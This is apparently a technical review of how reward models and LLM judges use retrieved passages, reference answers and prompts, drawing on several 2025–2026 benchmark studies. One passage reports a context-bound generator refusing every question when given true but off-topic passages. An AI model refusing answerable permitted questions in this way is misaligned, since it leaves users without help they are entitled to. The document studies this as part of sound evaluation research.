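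In the stronger example, the question is who wrote the screenplay for *Up*. None of the fifteen retrieved passages names the screenwriters of the 2009 Pixar film. The response labelled better names Bob Peterson and Pete Docter, which is correct, but it cites a passage that mentions neither. The response labelled worse says that one passage calls Ronnie del Carmen a screenwriter in connection with a children's book based on the film, and that no other passage names the screenwriter. It slightly misreads the passage, since del Carmen illustrated the book, but it is far closer to what the retrieved passages support.

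The preferred response in this pair gives a correct answer from memory but attaches a false citation. RAGferee-14B chose the more cautious response when it had the passages, and the one with the correct names when it didn't. It therefore lost a point with the passages for behaving as it was trained to. The label may also break the benchmark's own rules. The question resembles those in PopQA, which Jin and colleagues used only for abstention and conflict pairs, and none of the passages is an obvious fake. If this is an abstention pair, the more cautious response should have been preferred.

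The other example asks who directed *Man of the House*, a title shared by a 1995 film and a 2005 film. One passage correctly names Stephen Herek as the director of the 2005 film, while four invented passages credit Quentin Tarantino. The preferred response wavers between Herek and Tarantino before settling on Herek, and it invents a director, "Paul Day", for the 1995 film. The rejected response concludes that Tarantino directed both films. Both responses are bad, but the documents are clearly relevant, and the label is defensible because the preferred response ends up with the right director for the 2005 film.

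The examples Jin and colleagues chose to illustrate their benchmark support the critics more. One question asks for the naval rank of Hugh H. Goodwin. Both responses correctly give vice admiral, and the winner adds a list of eight ranks with dates. A reward model could choose it just by preferring detail, whereas ContextualJudgeBench would probably penalize it for including more than the user asked for. In a multi-hop pair, both responses give the correct birth date for the dancer Mikhail Baryshnikov. The loser first claims that the source doesn't provide the date and then quotes it from the same source, a contradiction that is visible without the documents.

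A few printed pairs can't show how common such cases are among the 1,485 pairs, and Coman and colleagues had a reason to choose unflattering ones. A better test would be to have people judge a random sample without the documents and then with them, and to count how often their judgments change.

### Truth and faithfulness when documents conflict

In one of the conflict pairs, the question is which mountain is the highest in Great Britain. Two passages give Ben Nevis, and four false ones give "Mount Glencoe". The better response answers Ben Nevis and warns that the other four passages are wrong. The worse one answers Mount Glencoe.

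With the passages present, the RAGferee models were right on only 37.0% to 48.4% of the conflict pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the passages removed, the models were right on 65.8% to 72.3%. The accuracy of a scorer that ignored context couldn't change like this, which is good evidence that the passages affect these models' rankings. The result also shows that the false passages often led the models to rank the wrong answer higher.

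One likely cause is that, in their training data, a sentence was labelled as supported if a single excerpt supported it, even if other passages contradicted it. The invented passages also tend to state the wrong answer outright and repeat it several times, which may make it look better supported than the true one.

Judging responses on faithfulness to the context rather than truth doesn't fully excuse these errors. The context contains support for both mountains, so a judge of faithfulness has no particular reason to favour the false one. The losing response also misreports its source by claiming that one of the Ben Nevis passages calls Mount Glencoe the highest mountain, so a careful judge of faithfulness should have picked Ben Nevis.

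The two Skywork models were right on 79.9% and 78.8% of the conflict pairs when given the documents, and on 77.2% and 78.3% without them. Their accuracy would look the same whether they recognised the false passages and discounted them or relied on their own knowledge throughout.

Faithfulness and truth conflict when the documents contain only the wrong answer, as with a museum page that still gives last month's closing time. Suppose this happens in 30 of 100 pairs, and the documents are right in the rest. A judge that always picks the answer in the documents scores 100% if the labels are based on faithfulness and 70% if they are based on truth. A judge that ignores the documents but always picks the true answer scores 70% and 100%, respectively.

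Actual models show a similar reversal. On ContextualJudgeBench, RAGferee-24B scored 75.2% and Skywork-Reward-27B scored 59.7%, but on RAG-RewardBench, Skywork-Reward-27B led with 74.1% to RAGferee-24B's 61.5%. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as how they treat privacy and conciseness, so the choice between truth and faithfulness explains only part of the reversal.

The case for rewarding truth over agreement with the passages is strongest when retrieval is unreliable. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 misleading passages on questions they could answer from their own knowledge. As the share of misleading passages grew, both models abandoned more of their correct answers. They also became more confident, even when only about a third of the passages were misleading. A reward model that favours whatever the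 passages state would reinforce this behaviour in training.

Strict faithfulness to the context can lower accuracy even when the documents are true. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a generator told to answer only from its context was about six points less accurate with ordinary retrieved passages than with no context, where it scored 83.7%. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. When all the passages were true but off-topic, it refused to answer all 147 times. The study used questions about well-known people and things, which favors the model's own knowledge, and the test without context had to use a different instruction.

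For a small museum's opening hours or a company's internal records, the comparison would probably be reversed, because the model has little relevant knowledge. A judge asked to reward truth has the same limitation. It can pick Ben Nevis over Mount Glencoe because it has already learned the answer, but given two conflicting closing times, it can only assess which source is more reliable. High accuracy on conflicts about famous facts therefore doesn't imply good judgment about obscure ones. Faithfulness is the more practical standard for obscure facts, since the judge has the information it needs to apply it. Where sources disagree, a response can satisfy both standards by reporting the disagreement and explaining which source seems more reliable.

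### The missing test on ContextualJudgeBench

No one appears to have published the same removal test on ContextualJudgeBench. Coman and colleagues write that their models' accuracy there drops much closer to chance without the context, but they had also trained those models without it. On RAG-RewardBench, they removed the context only during judging. The two experiments therefore can't show which benchmark depends more on its documents.

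It is unknown how much of their accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench the general models would keep without the context, or whether the RAGferee models would keep their lead. The models trained without context scored only a few points above chance on that benchmark, which suggests that the responses alone contain little evidence of which one is better. A judge with more knowledge, such as o1, might still get many more of the pairs right without the context.

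The reverse test, running the models trained without context on RAG-RewardBench, is also missing. If they scored around 70% there, compared with the mid-fifties on ContextualJudgeBench, that would be direct evidence that the documents matter less on RAG-RewardBench. Either test would be easy to run, since both benchmarks and the training data are public.

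## Judges whose own knowledge contradicts what they are given

A judge can often answer a famous question from its own knowledge, so a correct verdict doesn't show that it used the text in its input. A more revealing test is to give the judge text that contradicts that knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with reference answers, the short correct answers that many evaluations put in the judge's prompt. The judge only has to check whether a response agrees with the reference, but many judges got this wrong when the reference was false.

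### Crossing two references with two responses

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (real search queries), PopQA (facts about people, places and works of varying fame) and SciQ (school science). They added 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time.

They replaced the correct reference in two ways. A random swap uses an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the same set. A plausible swap uses a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to resemble a mistake someone might make. For example, when the question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the correct reference is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

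GPT-4o then wrote one response in full sentences for the correct answer and one for the false answer. The judge grades each response separately under each reference, so these are crossed pairs with one verdict per response:

| Reference in the prompt | Response names Buffon | Response names Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Correct | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Incorrect | Correct |

Accuracy under each reference is the average of the two cells in its row. The reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG) is the difference between the rows:

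RPAG = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ

ACCᵒ is the accuracy with the original reference and ACCˢ the accuracy with the swapped one. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0. A judge that ignores the reference and grades from its own perfect knowledge scores 100% with the original reference and 0% with the swapped one, a gap of 100. A judge that follows the original reference but rejects every response when the reference is swapped has an ACCˢ of 50% and a gap of 50.

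A judge with a small gap can still score poorly with both the original and the swapped references. On SciQ with plausible swaps, Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.2% with the original references and 64.0% with the swapped ones, a gap of only 9.2 points.

### How far accuracy falls

The thirteen judges are generative models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percent accuracy of eight of them on SciQ. "Think" marks models trained to reason at length before answering.

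| Judge | Random swaps: original reference | Random swaps: swapped reference | Plausible swaps: original reference | Plausible swaps: swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 98.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 97.3 | 86.9 |
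| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Random swaps produce much larger gaps than plausible ones. GPT-4o's gap is 48.7 points under random swaps and 22.0 under plausible swaps on SciQ, 37.3 and 13.0 on NQ-Open, 32.8 and 8.4 on FreshQA, and 27.1 and 10.9 on PopQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that random swaps conflict more strongly with the judge's knowledge, and that the gap is largest on SciQ because models have learned its stable scientific facts especially well.

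SciQ's random swaps may also be less plausible. Matching by type works for people and dates, but many SciQ answers are common nouns, which have no type in the labelling scheme. One question asks what series of things Iceland is made up of. The answer is volcanoes, and a random swap could presumably be any other common noun in the set. But GPT-4o's gap is also largest on SciQ under plausible swaps, so well-learned facts probably matter too.

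### Rejecting both responses, or accepting both

GPT-4o's 49.8% looks like guessing, but it isn't. Lee and colleagues also report accuracy for each combination of reference and response, which shows how often a judge accepted each response when the reference was swapped. These are the rates for random swaps on SciQ, in percent:

| Judge | Accepts the response with the original answer | Accepts the response with the swapped answer |
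|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference perfectly | 0 | 100 |
| Goes only by correct knowledge | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 76.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 25.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 8.2 | 98.8 |

When given a false reference, GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of response. With the original reference, it had accepted about 96% of the responses that gave the original answer, so the reference affected its verdicts. GPT-4o seems to accept a response only if it agrees with both the reference and the model's own knowledge, which few responses can do when the reference is false.

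Lee and colleagues emphasise the error of rejecting a response that matches the reference. This is the main error for GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B, but Qwen-3-4B-think nearly always accepted the matching response and also accepted 76% of the responses that contradicted the reference. Perhaps it accepted a response that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B scored below 50% overall, which a judge could not do by always accepting or always rejecting. They accepted the original answer much more often than the swapped one, so their own knowledge outweighed the reference.

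If a reward model behaved like GPT-4o here, a passage that contradicted its knowledge would remove the familiar answer's advantage, so the model would score that answer and the passage's answer equally. In the notation for splitting a score, m would be just large enough to cancel the difference in b.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Lee and colleagues write that all the judges lose substantial accuracy and that greater capacity doesn't fix this. Their figures for GPT-5 don't support that claim. Its largest gap on the four question sets is 2.8 points, and its accuracy with swapped references never falls below 95.1%. GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, which could have helped it, but it also does well on the random swaps, which it didn't write.

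The claim is better supported if capacity means only size. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap is 23.7 points for Qwen-3-4B and 28.9 for Qwen-3-30B. For Qwen-2.5, it is 23.7 with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion. Among models that don't reason first, increasing size didn't reliably narrow the gap.

Training a model to reason helped much more. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B has a gap of 49.3 points, and its thinking version has a gap of 13.8. Size also seems to help once a model reasons, since the smaller thinking model's gap is 40.0. That comparison rests on two models, but GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, fits the pattern. So the problem looks more like a weakness of particular judges, many of them from 2024, than a fundamental limit of language models as judges.

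### Evidence that the judge's own knowledge is the cause

Judges might fail on swapped references just because the task is unusual. To check this, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly and kept the ones where its answer differed from the original reference. They then used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap nearly disappeared, so the judges could follow a changed reference when it agreed with their own answer.

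This result also complicates the explanation, because it shows that a reference's disagreement with the judge's answer is not enough to cause the failure. On these questions, the original reference, not the swapped one, contradicts the judge's answer. A judge that always preferred its own answer would do very badly with the original reference and very well with the swapped one, for a gap near −100. A gap near zero means that the judges followed both references about equally well.

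The judge's confidence probably matters more. GPT-4o's answer differed from the reference on 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions. It was probably unsure about many of these, and some answers may differ only in wording. For example, a question in one of the sets asks for a word that means separation of church and state. The reference is "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism". A judge could easily accept either as the reference.

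The results on popularity fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with names from either the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views or the 50 with the fewest. For every judge, the gap was larger with the famous names. In one example, the question is who played the Elephant Man in the film, and the reference changes from John Hurt to Dwayne Johnson. A judge has good reason to treat this answer as wrong, and would have less reason if the new name were obscure.

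The gap was also small on FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly, and larger on those with stable answers. A judge has probably learned the changing facts less firmly, so it is less likely to favor its own knowledge over the reference.

### What better prompts achieved

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table gives the gap in percentage points, first averaged over the four question sets and then for SciQ alone.

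| Prompt | Average, random swaps | Average, plausible swaps | SciQ, random swaps | SciQ, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning, with a vote over several samples | 41.1 | 5.7 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

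The explicit instruction warned GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it not to use outside knowledge. It cut the average gap for random swaps by a third but hardly changed the gap for plausible swaps. The worked examples, which included the goalkeeper question with Joyce John II as the correct answer, helped very little.

Asking for reasoning roughly halved the gap for plausible swaps. For random swaps, it widened the gap on three of the four sets, and by a lot on SciQ. Lee and colleagues read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases that it had graded correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. In all 50, it used its own knowledge to override the reference. In one, both the reference and the response named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o noted that the response matched the reference, but said both were wrong because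 the enemy is Shere Khan, and graded the response incorrect.

That follows the prompt poorly, but it's a sensible reaction to a faulty answer key. A person grading exams would probably question such a reference before using it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps can look implausible but argue that the judge's role is to follow the reference anyway. Plausible swaps are a fairer test of that role, because following a false reference is only useful if the reference could have been right.

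When asked to reason, GPT-4o used its reasoning to justify its own answer, whereas the thinking models and GPT-5, which are trained to reason, mostly accepted the response that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the right verdict contradicts the model's own knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

### A newer model that answers from conflicting passages

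Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, argue that the problem persists in newer models. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, from December 2025. They first recorded which answers each model consistently endorsed. They then gave it passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly, or contradicted them implausibly, and asked it to choose among four options.

When told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy was about 46 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge, and GPT-5.2's was about 31 points lower. GPT-5.2's drop is much larger than GPT-5's gap of at most 2.8 points as a judge, but the tasks were different. GPT-5.2 had to interpret a passage and choose an answer, while GPT-5 only had to check whether a response named the same thing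 as the reference.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage implausibly contradicted it and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. This drop shows that GPT-5.2 followed the passage when it shouldn't have, and a judge with the same tendency would be more likely to follow a swapped reference. Sun and colleagues cite the drop as a sign that stronger models may be more biased judges, but a judge biased in that way relies too much on its own knowledge, and GPT-5.2 did the opposite here.

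Their direct evidence about judges is limited to GPT-4o and 50 examples. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human annotators, and 0.90 between the annotators. With so few examples, that difference is perhaps three or four verdicts.

One disagreement shows how hard it is to say which verdict is better. The question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes." The response agreed, but it also repeated an implausible passage's advice to sand down the tooth and apply motor oil. The prompt told GPT-4o not to fact-check and to allow false details if the main answer was right. GPT-4o graded the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This broke the grading rule, but few developers would want a reward model that gave this response a high score.

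### Safety judges and unfamiliar definitions

Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern in their thirteen safety judges. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were models trained for safety work.

Notes explaining unfamiliar terms helped when the judge lacked the knowledge. On 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, the notes raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, notes on regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already understood the terms.

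The flip rates are consistent with this. The judges flipped about twice as often on the requests with new slang as on the multilingual ones, where the rate was below 30%. They also flipped more on requests containing words that were rarer in a large collection of web text.

Two new definitions of "unsafe" changed only about 5% of verdicts on the multilingual requests, when they should have changed more than 15%. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe.

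Deleting the original definition changed accuracy by about 0.02 at most, apparently because the judges had learned something close to it in training. Good results under the original definition therefore don't show that the judge used it, and the same is true of a reference answer that the judge already knows.

Most of the judges could follow a definition given in the prompt. When it defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe, they labelled more than 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. Some had trouble when this rule conflicted with their safety training. The Claude models and Tiny Aya were wrong 15% to 45% of the time on requests that really were unsafe but had nothing to do with sport, and so counted as safe under the rule.

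Removing the word "safety" also helped. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same categories but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe", the judges made more than twice as many of the changes the new definitions required. Balanced accuracy rose in eight of the ten comparisons. In one of the other two, which applied the stricter definition to multilingual requests together with a model's responses, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

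These safety judges were prompted to answer without explaining. Some might have followed the definitions more closely if they had reasoned first, since thinking models did much better in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a related failure with grading criteria. It used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, with responses from Gemma and LLaMA, and had another model reverse the meaning of each criterion while the conversation and response stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma responses and 32.2% of those with LLaMA responses.

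The paper assumes that every verdict should flip, which is correct only if each new criterion exactly negates the old one. Suppose a criterion changes from "advises seeing a doctor" to "advises against seeing a doctor". A response that never mentions doctors fails both, so its verdict should stay the same. Such cases could explain part of the shortfall, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

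### From reference answers to retrieved passages

Whether a judge is given a reference answer or a retrieved passage, it should compare the response with that text and set aside its own answer. Judges could be worse at this in RAG, where they have more opportunity to rely on their own knowledge. A reference is short and the prompt presents it as the correct answer, whereas the judge has to interpret a passage, and the prompt may ask whether the response is helpful and accurate as well as whether the passage supports it.

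It could also be milder, because a passage can give reasons. Sun and colleagues added explanations to plausible passages that contradicted the models' knowledge. When told to use only the passage, four of the five open models followed it more often with the explanations than without them, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5%. Repeating the same passage also made models rely on it more. A judge that rejects "Joyce John II" as a bare answer might accept it when it comes from a match report that describes the award ceremony.

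The greater length of passages probably matters less than one might expect. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the most relevant 11% of a source, and it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

The kind of task matters more, because a reference is only one of the many acceptable responses a source can support. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge of news summaries did no better with only a correct reference summary (balanced accuracy 0.552) than with neither the reference nor the article (0.565). Adding the reference alongside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Lee and colleagues' results all come from short factual questions, so they may apply to short factual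 answers in RAG but not to summaries or long explanations.

RAG judges also usually compare two responses, whereas the judges here graded one response or request at a time. GPT-4o rejected both responses at nearly the same rate on SciQ, so we can't tell from its verdicts which one it would have preferred. None of these studies tested scalar reward models. Those models get no instruction to prioritize the context over their own knowledge, so what they do when the two conflict depends on their training. The RAGferee models, which were trained to reward responses supported by the context, made the opposite error on RAG-RewardBench and often followed false passages.

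How much this matters in practice depends on how often the context contradicts something the judge learned well in training. That will rarely happen with the museum's closing time or a company's internal documents. The risk is greater for well-known facts that have recently changed, such as a decades-old sporting record that was broken last week. A new article would give the right answer, but a judge trained before the record was broken might still prefer a response with the old one.

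## Reward models scored without the question or with the wrong one

Outside RAG, researchers have removed or replaced the question, rather than a retrieved passage, in tests of reward models that output a number. Removing the question often changes little, but replacing it with the wrong one changes a lot.

### Maths scorers with altered inputs

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (February 2025), Xu, Dong and colleagues tested four reward models that score solutions to maths problems. They are a different Salesforce team from the one that made ContextualJudgeBench. Two of the models are Skywork-o1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are RLHFlow models built on Llama-3.1-8B. One of the Llama models is an outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution one score. The other three models tested are process reward models, which score each step, and the team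 used the last step's score. Such models learn from single solutions labelled right or wrong, so the score estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

The problems came from five collections, from the school word problems of GSM8K to the competition problems of OlympiadBench. The team altered the scorer's input in six ways:

- deleting the question
- deleting the first half of the solution's steps
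- deleting the second half
- deleting all the steps and leaving only the final answer
- shuffling the questions, so that each solution appeared with someone else's question
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones

Deleting the question changed the 1.5B Skywork model's scores the least, counting both increases and decreases. Shuffling the questions had a moderate effect, and altering the numbers had a larger one, especially on GSM8K. Of the deletions, leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

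They then measured how much each change altered the ranking of several solutions to one problem, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same. Deleting the question gave the highest correlation whether there were 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions. Deleting the first half of the steps lowered the correlation much more, and shuffling the questions also lowered it noticeably.

Xu and colleagues also report that rankings became more consistent when there were more solutions to rank, but part of that increase is probably a statistical artefact, because Spearman's correlation tends to be too low on short lists. For two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9, the expected Spearman correlation is about 0.78 with 4 solutions and 0.88 with 32.

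### The best-of-N results

The table shows whether the scorer still picks good solutions, which is the more practical test. It gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four of the collections. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7B maths model, and the Llama models chose among 8 from a much weaker 1B model.

| Scorer | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | First half deleted | Second half deleted | Questions shuffled |
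|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the 1.5B Skywork model lost only 0.4 points, but selection had gained only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. The averages are also noisy. Deleting the question lowered the 7B Skywork model's score by 2.0 points on MATH500 and raised it by 2.6 on Minerva Math, and these changes nearly cancel in the average.

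The results are clearer for the Llama scorers because selection helped the weak solver much more. Without the question, the outcome model loses 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had gained, almost a third, though Xu and colleagues call this a minor degradation. It loses the same amount without the first half of the solution and slightly less without the second half. For this scorer, the results therefore don't support the paper's view that the question matters less than the reasoning steps.

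Still, all four models keep between 71% and 93% of the gain from selection when the question is removed. Similarly, the general reward models on RAG-RewardBench kept about four fifths of their above-chance accuracy without the retrieved documents.

### Why the wrong question does more damage

With shuffled questions, the 7B Skywork model keeps only 0.3 of its 3.0 points, and both Llama models give slightly worse results than no selection. These changes show that the models' scores depend on the question.

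A model that checks the solution against the question when there is one, and otherwise judges the solution on its own, would produce both results. Suppose the problem is: "A museum sells 40 adult tickets at $6 and 25 child tickets at $3. How much does it take?" Three solutions might be:

- 40 × 6 = 240 and 25 × 3 = 75, so $315.
- 40 × 6 = 240 and 25 × 3 = 65, so $305.
- 40 × 6 = 240 and 25 × 6 = 150, so $390.

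The second solution contains an arithmetic error that a scorer can find without the question. The third is internally correct but uses the wrong price for child tickets, so a scorer needs the question to find the mistake. Deleting the question therefore hurts only to the extent that the candidates contain mistakes like the one in the third solution. Weak solvers may misread problems more often, which could be one reason deletion hurt the Llama scorers more.

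Suppose the scorer is given these three solutions with a question about the speed of a train, which none of them answers correctly. A perfect scorer would give all three very low scores and have no basis for choosing among them, so best-of-N accuracy would fall to about the level of no selection. Accuracy fell roughly that far for three of the four models. The 1.5B Skywork model kept about half of its gain, perhaps because its scores depended more on the solution alone, but a one-point difference is weak evidence.

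Altering the numbers changed the scores more, which also fits this account. If child tickets cost $11 in the altered question, the conflict with "25 × 3" is easy to locate, and a solution that was correct for the original question should score lower. However, the team measured only the size of the score change, not its direction, so these figures can't show whether a scorer correctly rejected the solution or the altered question just made its scoring unreliable.

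### Whether the claim about causality follows

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution's internal consistency rather than its causal relationship to the question. Their recommendations include training on counterfactual problems.

The deletion results don't establish that reward models ignore the question, because a full solution usually restates much of the problem, so much of the question's information stays in the input. Anyone who reads "40 × 6 = 240 and 25 × 3 = 75, so $315" can reconstruct most of the ticket question. A person grading these solutions without the question would also catch the $305 answer and miss the $390 one, but that wouldn't show that the person ignores questions when they are available.

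The shuffling results, by contrast, suggest that reward models do use the question. A solution's correctness itself depends on whether it is consistent with the question, and a scorer that can no longer choose between solutions when given the wrong question must be responding to the question in some way. It might be responding only to the topic, which would be a shallow use of the question.

On these problems, a scorer can achieve most of its performance from the solution alone, so a high best-of-N score is poor evidence that it uses the question. It is still unknown how often the scorer misses answers like $390 when the question is present.

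Crossed pairs would test that. If the child price in the question changes from $3 to $6, the $390 solution becomes right and the $315 solution becomes wrong, so the ranking should reverse. Changing the numbers at random rarely has this effect, because it usually makes every candidate wrong.

### Poolwise: the same response under other prompts

In 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested general-purpose reward models with a broader set of prompt substitutions. They scored each response with its own prompt, with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", and with four random prompts from the same dataset. They also tried paraphrases and prompts that resembled the original.

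Replacing the prompt with a wrong one lowered the six main models' scores by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations on the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of responses that people rated for helpfulness. Depending on the model, 88% to 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four wrong ones, where chance is 20%. Paraphrasing the prompt moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations, so the models were responding to more than the wording.

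A reward model's scores include an offset that depends only on the prompt. This offset cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but not when one response is scored under different prompts. To check whether the offset explained the drop, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite sentence promising to do its best to help. That sentence scored highest under the original prompt 19% to 21% of the time, which is chance level. The drop therefore comes from the fit between prompt and response.

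A drop in score can leave the ranking unchanged, so a separate measure in the paper is more useful here. It estimates how many standard deviations the score rises, among responses to the same prompt, when the human rating rises by one. The last three columns of the table give this slope on the original HelpSteer set, which has four responses per prompt.

| Reward model | Score drop, HelpSteer2 | Score drop, HelpSteer | Slope, own prompt | Slope, generic instruction | Slope, wrong prompts |
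|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.65 | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM-8B | 3.25 | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Unlike in the maths study, removing the prompt greatly reduces the slope here. With only the generic instruction, three models keep between a third and a half of the slope, and the other three lose all of it or reverse. This is probably because answers to general requests restate the request less fully than maths solutions do. The slope may reverse because a detailed answer to one request fits a different request worse than a vague answer does. On HelpSteer2 the slopes also shrink, but all stay positive.

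The size of the score drop doesn't reliably predict how the ranking changes. Under the wrong prompt, ArmoRM has the largest drop on HelpSteer but still ranks responses somewhat as people do, while URM has a smaller drop and its ranking reverses. In the same paper's matched training runs, the scores of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained to predict ratings dropped by 2.75 standard deviations under wrong prompts, compared with 2.00 for models trained on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss, although the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, at 74% and 75%.

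Mao and colleagues found that the rankings of one reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, barely depended on the prompt. When they substituted other prompts from the same dataset, the model's score gaps between two responses stayed centred on their original values. They ran this test on the model's training data, so it could have memorised which response should win. Keeping the same preference is also not always a mistake when neither response answers the new prompt, since one may still be better written.

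The mismatch test is also sensitive to formatting. For many models, the conversation should end with a special marker. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, URM's drop on HelpSteer2 shrank from 3.25 standard deviations to 0.28. A developer who made this small formatting error could wrongly conclude that URM ignores the prompt.

### What this means for tests of retrieved context

Deleting the question and shuffling questions between solutions can give opposite impressions of how much a model uses the question. With the 7B Skywork scorer, deletion loses 0.2 points, which suggests that the scorer hardly uses the question, but shuffling loses 2.7 of the 3.0 points gained, which suggests that it depends on the question almost completely. Deletion measures how much the question adds to what the solution already reveals, while shuffling measures whether the scorer reacts to a conflict between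 the two.

Answers in RAG often restate the retrieved passages, as maths solutions restate their problems. Suppose a response says, "According to the museum's website, it closes at 9 p.m. on Thursdays," when the passage gives the time as 8 p.m. A scorer might detect the false attribution if it has the passage, but it can't without it. If few pairs in a benchmark contain such errors, removing the passages will have little effect even on a scorer that checks every attribution.

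A large drop in score after a mismatch is not evidence of careful checking. In Poolwise, prompts that asked for only part of the original request, or added to it, lowered the six models' scores by only 0.67 to 1.29 standard deviations, while random prompts lowered them by up to 3.9. A passage about parking is like a random prompt, and detecting that it doesn't fit requires little more than recognising the topic.

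A reward model that reacts to the wrong question doesn't necessarily use the retrieved passages. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has one of the largest score drops under wrong prompts, but in tests by Coman and colleagues, the closely related Skywork-Reward-8B preferred an answer to a refusal almost regardless of whether the passages contained the answer.

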